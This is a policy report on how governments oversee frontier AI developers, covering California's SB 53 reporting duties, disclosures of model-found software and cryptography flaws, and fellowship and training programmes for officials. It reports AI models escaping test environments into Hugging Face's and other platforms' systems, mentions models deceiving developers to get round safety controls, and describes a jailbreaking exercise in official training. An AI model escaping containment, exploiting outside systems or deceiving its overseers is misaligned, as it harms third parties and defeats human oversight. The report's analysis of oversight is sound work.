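Developers report to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), an office better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes. It runs a secure portal through its cybersecurity centre, which members of the public can use as well. The main duties, as the National Law Review, the California Assembly's analysis of the bill and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describe them, are these:

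| What the developer must provide | When | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks | Published and kept up to date | The public |
| A report on a model's abilities, limits and safety assessments | Before deploying a new or substantially changed model | The public |
| A report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES, in confidence |
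| A warning of an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Law enforcement |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Cal OES, in confidence |

All frontier developers must report incidents, but only the largest have duties concerning frameworks and internal use. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a crime that a model commits by itself, or loss of control.

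An incident report can be very short. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lists four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. That is enough to alert an office but not enough for it to judge what went wrong, because the list does not include test results, records of what the model did, or access to the model.

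The law also divides the work among several bodies. Cal OES receives the confidential reports and must limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, and the California Department of Technology recommends changes to the law each year, according to the signing notice from the Governor of California (2025). From 2027 Cal OES will publish a report on the incidents, but Johnson (2025) notes that it will be anonymous, so readers won't learn which models were involved.

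The law's first prominent test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, which meant OpenAI did not have to report it. The law's definition of a critical safety incident suggests why. Loss of control counts if it results in death or bodily injury, but this was a computer break-in. Harm from a catastrophic risk can also count, as can a model deceiving its own developer to get around safety controls, but the state evidently did not think either applied. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho's outlet that California should have adopted his earlier, stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed.

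In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 and expand the law's safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). This fits the theory that a developer can benefit from a regulator able to check its claims, though a company may also have other reasons to support a law that binds its competitors.

The fullest study of how to put SB 53 into practice is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts developers, who have much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims about risks and about how well those practices work. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma, since rules made too early may lock in bad policy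 and waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Compulsory reports are meant to supply evidence for better rules later.

Critics doubt that the second part of the bargain exists yet. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues are more hopeful, but they too write that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also list how incident reports are sorted among the early decisions that will shape the system for years. Someone at Cal OES has to decide from a developer's few plain sentences whether an incident is a nuisance or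 an emergency, and that takes practised judgement.

Cal OES has hired at least one person with relevant knowledge, Michael Chen, who had worked on the Carnegie report at the University of Oxford. Of the report's other contributors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, is at OpenAI. So the state emergency office recruits from the same small group of people as the companies that report to it. It is unclear from this one hire how many specialists Cal OES has, or whether Chen reads the incident reports.

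California has also begun to set up outside checks. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029, but neither law requires developers to be audited (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In November, the state's Government Operations Agency, after consulting four outside experts and Cal OES, recommended compulsory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) justifies the plan by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. The legislature would still have to pass most of the recommendations.

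The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that New York and Illinois, like California, have built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. New York's RAISE Act at first differed markedly from California's SB 53 in its definitions, duties and penalties. By March 2026, legislators had amended it to bring it close to SB 53, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The similarity spares developers from meeting three different sets of demands, but it also means that officials in all three states will depend on much the same accounts from the same companies, so comparing those accounts will not help them check what a developer reports.

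### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), a newsletter article from The Rupture Brief, reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. They may be compatible, since a weakness can be serious for state secrets long before it endangers bank accounts. But a bank supervisor in another country, with no cryptographer to ask, had to choose which notice to act on.

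Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves in a joint statement, which said that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The faults lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and which the US government has adopted to resist attack by future quantum computers. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and had consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they named no algorithm and will not publish their methods.

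So the companies shared the knowledge with the US government, and the public then got a much reduced version. Most financial regulators apparently got only that version, although the banks they oversee rely heavily on cryptography.

The US agencies passed on the companies' claim and also gave it some backing. Hardly any outsider could check the claim, and neither company, however sincere, is a neutral judge of its own model's achievements. But the NSA employs its own cryptographers, and it put its name to a warning, so officials elsewhere had some reason besides the companies' word to take the matter seriously. News reports of the planned Mythos briefing mention no comparable backing for what Anthropic would tell the FSB's members.

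Supervisors needed an outside check because they could not tell from Anthropic's announcement alone how much of the alarm about Mythos was justified. A company that calls its model dangerous appears to be speaking against its own interest, which is a reason to give the warning extra belief. But announcing that a model can break into any major operating system also advertises the model. Anthropic did give up sales by restricting Mythos, which supports the warning's sincerity.

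### Speed, order and the missing comparison

It is fairly clear that in both voluntary cases American companies and officials knew first, and most authorities elsewhere had to rely on public statements. With Mythos, some large foreign banks also got access before many supervisors did.

Speed is harder to measure. The UK authorities wrote to their companies about five weeks after the Mythos announcement, and the G20 received its letter after about twenty, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how long the company had known before April. The cryptography record has the same gap, because the companies will not give exact dates for their discoveries, and "promptly" could mean a day or a month. California's 15 days is only a legal limit, and the reports that would show how long developers take are confidential.

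It is even harder to work out what regulators would have done if developers had told them nothing directly. By the time Bailey wrote to the G20 in August, the Hugging Face break-in had happened, Britain's cybersecurity agency had warned of a wave of urgent software repairs, and the IMF had said that AI could turn cyber risk into a "macro-financial shock". Bailey had also named fighting in the Gulf, alongside Mythos, as a reason why cyber risk had become a higher priority for regulators. Any of these might have prompted a similar letter. The UK statement of 15 May mostly restated existing guidance, so the authorities might have issued something like it based on news reports.

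A fair comparison between countries would help, but it is hard to make. A researcher could test whether banks repaired flaws faster where supervisors had early briefings than where they had none, but the countries with early briefings also tend to have larger banks, more technical staff and better relations with Washington. The FSB also set out to share information with all its members. If it succeeded, it reduced the difference between briefed and unbriefed countries that the comparison depends on.

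The cryptography case offers a slightly better baseline, because Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the new standards over several years. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and it is reasonable to credit the discovery with most of that change. The NSA also advised an immediate transition. But these responses to the discovery don't show whether telling the government privately led to better decisions than telling everyone on the same day would have.

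The public record is also skewed towards disclosures dramatic enough for reporters to pursue or companies to announce. A developer that quietly told a regulator about a fault, and saw it dealt with, would leave little trace, as would one that kept a fault to itself. Some of these cases reach behaviour, one of Kirkpatrick's four levels, because officials wrote letters, held meetings and issued advice. None of them shows whether any bank was safer as a result, which is the last level.

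### Telling a few people or many

The argument for telling only a few people is strong when the knowledge can be used in an attack. A precise description of an unrepaired flaw helps whoever reads it first, and a model that turns flaws into working attacks would help a criminal more than any description. Anthropic gave Mythos first to companies that make widely used software, so that they had a chance to repair their products before attackers had similar tools. A repair to an operating system also protects banks in countries that never had access to Mythos. In their December statement, the two developers argue for testing models before release on the same grounds, that early discovery gives defenders time.

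The amount of time is uncertain. One reason, which Anthropic and OpenAI point out in the same statement, is that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research. If a rival is six months behind, a secret lasts about six months, and those left out of the first group have about six months less to prepare.

The complaint about unequal access is partly about fairness, because banks outside the United States face the same attackers with less warning, and a private company and one government decide who gets help. It is also about safety, because financial systems are connected. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes the letter in which Bailey wrote that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". An attack on a badly prepared bank in one country can spread losses to well-prepared banks elsewhere, so even the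 countries with the best access have a stake in what the others know. Bailey therefore asked for safe release "on a global basis".

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because supervisors rarely need the dangerous details. A supervisor deciding how fast banks must repair their software would benefit from knowing how many severe flaws Mythos found in products that banks use, how many the makers had repaired, and how long an attack took to write. A developer could share most of that without supplying a working attack. If supervisors doubted the figures, a technical institute could run the model on behalf of several of them and report what it found. Those asking for a regulator-mediated arrangement may have had this in mind. The institute would need the developer's consent and, after the events of 2026, probably the US government's.

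Developers can safely share less about weaknesses in cryptography, because naming the weak algorithm would show attackers where to look. Regulators also need the details less, because the advice is to move to the post-quantum standards whichever algorithm is weak. But a large bank cannot replace all its systems at once, and a supervisor who does not know which ones are weakest cannot tell it where to begin.

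## Fellowships and secondments: programme records and evaluations

A public body can use a developer's report only if someone there can interpret it, and many bring in outside specialists temporarily to do this. Two American non-profits, TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, have placed more than 200 specialists in Washington since 2016. Both publish figures on where their fellows are placed and what jobs they take next. Their records include much less about what the host offices learned, and few of the hosts they name are regulators.

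### From application to office

TechCongress puts technologists in Congress for a year. The 16 fellows of 2026 arrived in January and spent three weeks learning how committees work, how to write a memo and how to plan a hearing, according to TechCongress (2026). They met congressional staff at a launch event on 29 January, then spent February and March interviewing with offices that might take them. Equal numbers of fellows work for each party.

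Horizon sends specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies to federal agencies and think tanks as well as Congress. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* reproduces the announcement for the 2027 cohort, which goes through four stages:

1. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, give references and do a short paid work test. They must know their technology but need no policy experience.
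2. From January to March, the chosen fellows train part-time and remotely in how the federal government works and how to write for it. They finish with a weekend in Washington.
3. In April and May, they approach the hosts they prefer, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon. Most receive several offers.
4. From about the summer, they work full-time for the host, which directs and supervises them. Horizon pays them.

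Junior fellows can go only to think tanks and serve for six months, while the others serve for a year, with a possible second term. Some fellows divide their time between hosts. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World* describes one who planned to start at a think tank and then move to the executive branch.

Horizon pays fellows a standard salary of $130,000, which is above the top of the range that the EU AI Office advertised in 2025. Junior fellows get $78,000, and those in a new senior grade get at least $190,000. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, discussed pay in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), when the standard salary was $105,000. He said that pay should not put people off, but that if it is too high the programme will attract people who would never accept a government salary afterwards.

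The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a charity to pay a fellow who works in Congress or a federal agency. Most of the controversy over fellowships comes from having one organisation pay the fellow while another directs their work.

A technical institute can hire people itself, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that the institute's parent department also runs fellowships that bring people from industry into government for a year. A new evaluator at the institute joins dozens of technical colleagues, whereas a congressional fellow may be the only technologist in the office, and developers don't have to give that fellow access to anything.

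When a government hires experts directly, no donor funds their posts, but the connection to industry remains because governments and AI developers recruit from the same pool. GovAI, a research organisation with offices in London, ran three-month fellowships for 74 people in 2025. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the AI Security Institute among the places where people from its programmes went next.

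### Where the fellows go

| Programme | People placed | Hosts | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TechCongress | Over 130 since 2016 | Congress only | 35 became full-time congressional staff |
| Horizon | Over 80 from 2022 to early 2026, with 35 more due in 2026 | Federal agencies, Congress, think tanks | Over 90% of former fellows took full-time jobs in policy or government |

The Horizon totals come from a job advertisement by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and the other figures from the two programmes' announcements. The programmes count different things in the last column, so the large gap between them doesn't measure a difference in success. TechCongress counts only fellows who joined congressional staff, about a quarter of the total, and leaves out anyone who went to an agency. Horizon's "policy and government" presumably includes think tanks, so the share in public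 service must be somewhat lower than 90%.

Neither figure shows how many of these people would have entered government anyway. Horizon selects people who want a public career, so many of them should end up in one. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed selection would help estimate that number. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, relied on interviews with fellows and others who work in US policy. At the time, Horizon had placed just over 50 people, and everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in policy or public service. The fellows said Horizon had affected their career decisions, but Founders Pledge still thought it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

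For regulators, the type of host matters more than the total number of placements. TechCongress places no fellows in regulators. Horizon's announcement lists the State Department, the Commerce Department and the military research agency DARPA among past hosts, but doesn't break down placements by host. The clearest example of a placement in a regulator is at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. A data scientist there studied whether export controls could reduce risks from AI combined with biology, and received an offer to stay in government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

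Congress can pass laws requiring developers to disclose test results, and its committees can question executives in public, but it does not inspect models or fine anyone. Evidence from congressional offices is therefore only indirect evidence of whether a fellow would help a regulator judge a safety claim.

Not all fellows with AI experience spend their time on AI. One 2025 TechCongress fellow, who had built features for Microsoft's AI platform, worked on the resilience of the electricity grid, along with technology and telecommunications, in the office of California congressman Kevin Mullin.

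### What fellows and supervisors reported in 2018

In 2018, David Shorr evaluated TechCongress's first three classes of fellows for the organisation. He interviewed ten fellows: both members of the 2016 class, three from 2017 and five of the six then serving. He waited until the serving fellows' third month so that they would have something to report. He also spoke to seven senior staff, four Democrats and three Republicans, who had supervised eight of the ten fellows.

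All ten fellows told him which tools they had used to influence policy:

| Tool | Fellows who used it |
| --- | --- |
| Letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies | 7 |
| Preparing for hearings | 6 |
| Meetings in the office with outside groups | 5 |
| Roundtables | 3 |
| Internal memos and reports | 3 |
| Bills | 2 |
| Resolutions; amendments; commissioned studies; finding information fast | 1 each |

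Fellows can quickly learn to write letters, and letters can get results. One fellow said they shame recipients into acting, while another thought an office that really cared should legislate. Bills take longer than most fellowships last.

The meetings are the most relevant part for a regulator. Lobbyists and company representatives visit some committee offices almost constantly, and both fellows and supervisors valued having someone in these meetings who knew how the technology worked. Shorr called the fellows "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors". An official asking a developer how it chose its test cases needs similar help.

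Supervisors generally spoke well of the fellows. One said a fellow had made the office much faster, and another compared the improvement to high-definition television. In the first month, one fellow noticed that an agency had not updated its privacy protections as the law required. Most fellows could take on serious work within two months, though one admitted he had probably created more work than he saved at the start.

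One fellow with a lot of policy experience credited his success more to being an activist than a technologist. He thought engineers know far more than an office can use, and that the knowledge is useless without a sense of what is politically possible. Another fellow became warier of speaking about subjects he did not know at first hand after he disagreed with two current or former fellows about an issue in his own field. Speaking outside one's expertise is a danger with AI, since an office with one technologist will tend to ask that person about everything. Someone who has built recommendation systems may have no special ability to judge whether a frontier model can help make a weapon.

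Two supervisors compared TechCongress fellows with fellows from older programmes. One found the TechCongress fellows keener to take part than some health-policy fellows, who tended to watch. The other preferred them to the science fellows of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), who in this supervisor's experience struggled to get beyond their research specialties. Each comparison is one person's opinion, and both supervisors knew that TechCongress had commissioned the interviews.

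On Kirkpatrick's scale, the evaluation gives good evidence of reaction, because hosts and fellows were clearly pleased. It gives some evidence of learning, but mainly that the fellows learned how Congress works. Shorr asked in interviews whether colleagues had come to understand technology better or had changed whom they went to for advice, but his findings include no tally of the answers. The letters and hearings are evidence of behaviour, but they were reported by the people who did the work. The two offices' decisions to hire their fellows permanently are stronger evidence, because an office has to pay for that choice. The evaluation gives no evidence of results, and Shorr did not compare the hosts with offices that had no fellow.

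He said openly that, unlike a typical evaluation, the project did not set out to judge performance or look for weaknesses. It is best read as a careful description of the work by people who liked the programme. A separate confidential report covered how TechCongress ran its operation.

Horizon's published feedback on its career workshops is more limited. Nearly 90% of the 42 people at one three-day event reported being more excited about a policy career afterwards, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service (2026). Some now work at or with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American technical institute. The survey result measures participants' reactions, and attributing the jobs to the workshop would require a comparison with similar people who did not attend.

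### The dispute over donors

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, set up Horizon's fellowship in 2022 and provided nearly $3 million for the first cohort. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organisation has close links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

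In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the three senators leading the Senate's work on AI under Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that AI companies should need a licence, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, took the story as a warning that special interests can easily influence the government from inside.

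The critics in Politico's report raised different concerns. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the network would draw Congress's attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and lost privacy, and that licences would protect the leading companies from competition. The donors had ties to two of those companies, since Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, objected to any fellow working on a subject in which the funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House ethics office, mainly wanted disclosure.

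Horizon replied that it pursues no policy goals, does not select people for their views on AI risk and does not steer them to particular offices. Zwetsloot later told the Chronicle that Horizon refuses money from donors who want a specific policy outcome. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that strict rules for frontier models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

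An August 2022 document weakens the reply about selection. In it, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. The wording had gone from Horizon's website by the time Politico looked. Some early preference therefore seems likely, but this doesn't show that later cohorts were chosen the same way.

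By 2025, the argument had shifted from licences to chips. The Washington Examiner pointed out that many effective altruists want to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and that two Horizon fellows had worked on such controls. A third had served in the office of Jim Banks, a Republican senator who introduced a bill to give American customers priority for the best chips. Banks's office did not answer the newspaper's question about whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Horizon said its fellows and donors span the political spectrum, and the Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

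Horizon's funding has broadened, but it still relies heavily on the same family. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counts $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, based on US tax filings. The largest was $11.8 million, or 39%, from Good Ventures, which also belongs to Moskovitz and Tuna.

Developers pay for fellows too. In 2023, AAAS placed six AI specialists in the Senate. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that large technology companies were helping to pay them. A passage of the article reproduced on belfry.rip names Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. This looks like a clearer conflict of interest than Horizon's, because these companies sell the technology Congress was considering regulating.

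By September 2026, several members of the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism by name, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). The critics in Politico's reporting had feared that the movement would help the big AI companies, whereas these officials accused it of holding American AI back. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Horizon's announcement for 2027 lists the department among the places where its former fellows have found jobs.

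### Telling influence from presence

Politico and the Examiner established that the fellows worked in the offices, and sometimes that they worked on the relevant subject, but not that any office changed its position because of its fellow. An office that already cares about AI is more likely to ask for an AI fellow, so both the fellow and the bill may have the same cause. In the TechCongress evaluation, seven of ten decisions to take a fellow were based on the member's committee assignments. Banks could easily have written his bill without a fellow, since people worried about China's military want chip controls whatever they think about human extinction.

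Some offices also had more than one fellow. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds among the senators who took AAAS fellows, and Politico lists both among those with Horizon fellows. If either senator changed his views that autumn, it would be hard to tell whether a donor's funding had caused the change and, if so, which donor's.

Horizon probably holds the records needed for a better test of funder influence. Because most fellows receive several offers, some offices must have wanted a fellow who went elsewhere. A researcher could compare these offices with the host offices over two years, looking at their bills, letters and questions at hearings. If the hosts moved towards the funder's known positions and the other offices did not, that would suggest influence. If the hosts only asked more precise questions of both companies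 and campaigners, they would have gained expertise without adopting the funder's aims. The test would be imperfect because fellows may choose more active offices and the numbers are small. Dated drafts of bills would help, as they can show who added a clause and what the office wanted before.

Proof of influence would not show that the influence was improper, since a senator might adopt a fellow's view because it was right. Donors can also affect policy without instructing anyone, by paying for specialists in one kind of risk and not another. An office with a free expert on biological weapons and none on discrimination in hiring will probably do more about biological weapons. Zwetsloot's assurances do not address this, and neither would a rule against screening for beliefs.

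### The revolving door

Some of Horizon's fellows come directly from large AI companies. Zwetsloot responds to concerns about this by saying that former employees do not necessarily support those companies, and that some are quite critical because of what they saw there. Where fellows hope to work next may be a bigger concern than where they worked before.

Studies of whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes regulators more lenient have had mixed results. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them and to other likely employers. This leniency lowered the quality of patents, as measured by how often later patents cited them. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, and found in 2015 that those who later joined private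 law firms had generally been tougher enforcers, apparently because winning hard cases advertises a lawyer's skill. There were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

The difference may depend on what an employer can see. A law firm can see how well a government lawyer performs in court, whereas a company that receives a patent learns mainly that the examiner approved it. Assessing a frontier model could resemble either job. An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw that the developer missed has shown the ability that developers pay for, but one who accepts a weak safety report without objection has helped the developer in a way that others may not notice.

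Short placements could make the problem worse. Some evidence in the policy brief for Mila suggests that officials soften towards industry in their last year in post, and a fellow on a twelve-month term spends the whole placement in that year. However, if over 90% of Horizon's alumni stay in policy and government, few can be going straight to developers.

The risk also depends on the post. Patent examiners decide cases about named companies, as regulators do, whereas a congressional fellow advises someone else, usually on rules for the whole industry. The research therefore applies most directly to a specialist on loan to a regulator, who might assess a company's model and apply for a job there three months later. The brief's proposed remedy is a two-year wait before joining a company that one has overseen. That is a long restriction for a single year of service, and it might deter the engineers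 regulators most need. Keeping fellows off cases involving past and likely employers would restrict them less, but with so few frontier developers it could leave them with little to do. Neither rule would prevent cultural capture, which can happen without a job offer.

### What stays when the fellow goes

A one-year fellowship leaves little time for work in an office. TechCongress fellows finish interviewing with offices in March, so a fellow whose term ends in December works in one for about nine months and spends one or two of those learning the job. People in the 2018 evaluation said fellows became fully effective after a year, which is when most of them leave. They preferred extensions by mutual agreement to a longer standard term.

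When a fellow leaves, their memos remain, along with any letters and bill clauses they worked on. These record conclusions about the models of that year, but a successor without technical training cannot tell which conclusions are out of date. The office also loses the fellow's ability to judge new claims unless colleagues have learned it, and the programmes publish no measure of whether they do.

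The surest way for an office to keep a fellow's expertise is to hire the fellow, and TechCongress has aimed for this from the beginning. Its fellowship is meant to show an office what a technologist can do, so that the office creates a permanent post. The number of fellows hired has grown from two in 2018 to 35, including five from the class of 2025. One of the five now advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and permits for data centres.

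But by October 2026, ten years of fellowships had not made AI specialists a normal part of House offices. No member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to be the first, though he advertised the job as a fellowship. This is a demanding standard, because congressional staff nearly always cover several subjects.

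Permanent jobs in Congress are also insecure. Committee staff hold most of the technical knowledge there, and the majority party hires most of them, so a committee can quickly lose its experts when an election changes the majority.

From 1972 Congress had its own specialists at the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports in 23 years under a board balanced between the parties. The office cost $22 million a year when Congress abolished it in the 1990s. Members could still read its reports but could no longer put new questions to its staff. A science team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, took over part of the work in 2019 and has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing". He welcomes outside fellows but wonders why Congress borrows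 experts it could hire. Zwetsloot largely agrees, and has said he hopes programmes like his will one day be unnecessary.

Unlike a congressional office, a regulator can write what a departing specialist knew into its procedures. For example, a fellow could leave a list of questions to ask about every monitor. California's emergency office has gone further by putting someone with relevant knowledge on its own staff. Written procedures remain after a fellow leaves, but the office will still need someone with the same skill to notice when newer models have learned to pass the test.

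## Donor-funded AI training for public authorities: what the programme records show

Fellows leave, so an office also needs permanent staff who can question what developers tell it. Training is the obvious way to prepare them, and governments, UN agencies and charities pay for a lot of it. But most of the courses described below teach officials to use AI well in their own work. Few are meant for regulators, and the courses teach little about dangerous abilities in advanced models.

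### Who pays, who teaches and who attends

Governments that pay for AI training abroad often leave the teaching to an international organisation or a college. Bhutan has hosted two such courses. Japan's communications ministry supported a free 42-hour introduction to AI for telecommunications and its technical standards, according to the organiser, the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The Star's *Bhutan, Canada partner to strengthen AI policy and governance* (2026) describes Canada's course, which lasted a day and a half and covered public services, ethics and cybersecurity. The course was part of a regional programme that also held workshops in India, Nepal, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh with Humber Polytechnic, a Canadian college (LIRNEasia, 2026).

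UN bodies also design courses themselves. UNESCO offers civil servants a free 12-hour online course with Oxford University's business school, according to the UK National Commission for UNESCO's *Equipping policymakers for the AI-Era*. CoinGeek's *UNESCO pushes AI for development in Africa* reports that the agency has also promised to train at least 15,000 African civil servants and 5,000 judges and prosecutors. The World Bank and ITU sent representatives to a two-day workshop for more than 40 officials in Tbilisi in June 2026, according to UNDP's *Using AI in the public interest* (2026).

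Some training providers have commercial interests. In April 2026, the US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies in South-East Asia, co-organised a workshop that trained Philippine government departments to adopt AI, according to the Daily Tribune's *Gov’t pushes practical AI adoption training* (2026). Chinese institutions also provide training. The Star's *Advancing AI partnerships* (2026) reports that the Chinese Association of Automation helped to organise a 2026 programme for South-East Asia on frontier AI technologies and governance.

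Non-profits make up a smaller part of the field. AI Safety Asia, founded in 2024, trains officials and holds meetings between governments and researchers. The Global Center on AI Governance, launched in South Africa the same year, seems to work mainly through research. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) calls it influential in policy research and in the development of AI policy across Africa, but cites only the centre's own website for this.

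### UNESCO's programme for AI supervisors

The programme that comes closest to training regulators ran in Europe from December 2023 to December 2025. UNESCO taught officials who will help enforce the EU's AI Act. The EU funded the programme, and the main beneficiary was the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure. At the launch, the European Commission (2023) said that AI was developing faster than the rules meant to control it, and that authorities across the EU shared this problem.

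UNESCO first studied how authorities in the EU and elsewhere supervise AI, then trained officials, and finally consulted outside groups about what supervisors should do. The European Commission's *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities* lists the teaching materials. The three case studies cover an algorithm that determines unemployment benefits, a chatbot for public bodies, and the EU AI Act's rules on transparency labels. Officials could also use a training toolkit, a board game called Red Flag Rising, and a map of the steps a company must take to comply with the Act.

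More than 700 civil servants from over 15 EU countries attended in person. Eight specialised modules drew more than 200 registrations, or about 25 per module if each registration was for one module. The Commission doesn't give the number who finished or the budget, so the cost per official is unknown.

Of the participants who gave feedback, 97% said the training met their needs and expectations, and all said the case studies had improved their understanding of key concepts. The Commission does not give the number of respondents, so these figures could come from a small group. For example, 29 out of 30 respondents would round to 97%.

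On Kirkpatrick's scale, the first figure measures reaction. The second is about learning, but it records only what people thought they had learned. Asking officials to read a company's account of its benefits algorithm and list what was missing, for example, would have provided better evidence.

The project also contributed to a lasting institution, the Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities. UNESCO announced the network in Bangkok in June 2025, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation*. It was still looking for members in March 2026, when it held an information session in Gabon. The network could be more useful than the courses if a supervisor with a difficult case can call a colleague abroad who has already handled a similar one. Records of such calls, and of what the supervisor did next, would be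 evidence of behaviour.

### AI Safety Asia

AI Safety Asia's stated mission covers catastrophic risk, alongside harm to society and economic development, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Asia (AISA)*. This makes the organisation a useful contrast with UNESCO.

One of its courses is a half-day session for members of parliament and their staff, which AI Safety Asia's *Building National Capacity* sets out in detail. After a coffee break is subtracted, it lasts three and a quarter hours. The session has four aims:

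- to understand why AI is improving so fast, in terms of data, algorithms and computing power;
- to learn the technical language of large language models and connect it to serious safety risks;
- to compare regional and global rules and apply the best of them at home;
- to recognise harms such as bias, misinformation and manipulation, partly through a "jailbreaking" exercise, in which participants try to talk a model out of its safety rules.

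The exercise is probably the most useful part of the training for someone who will later have to judge a developer's claims. A legislator who has got a chatbot to break its rules in ten minutes is unlikely to accept "we trained the model to refuse" as proof of safety. But one successful attempt doesn't show how often the safeguard fails, or whether the answer would have helped a criminal. Evaluators spend most of their effort on those two questions, and learning to answer them takes longer than a morning.

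AI Safety Asia published the plan of the session without results, so there is no evidence at any of Kirkpatrick's levels.

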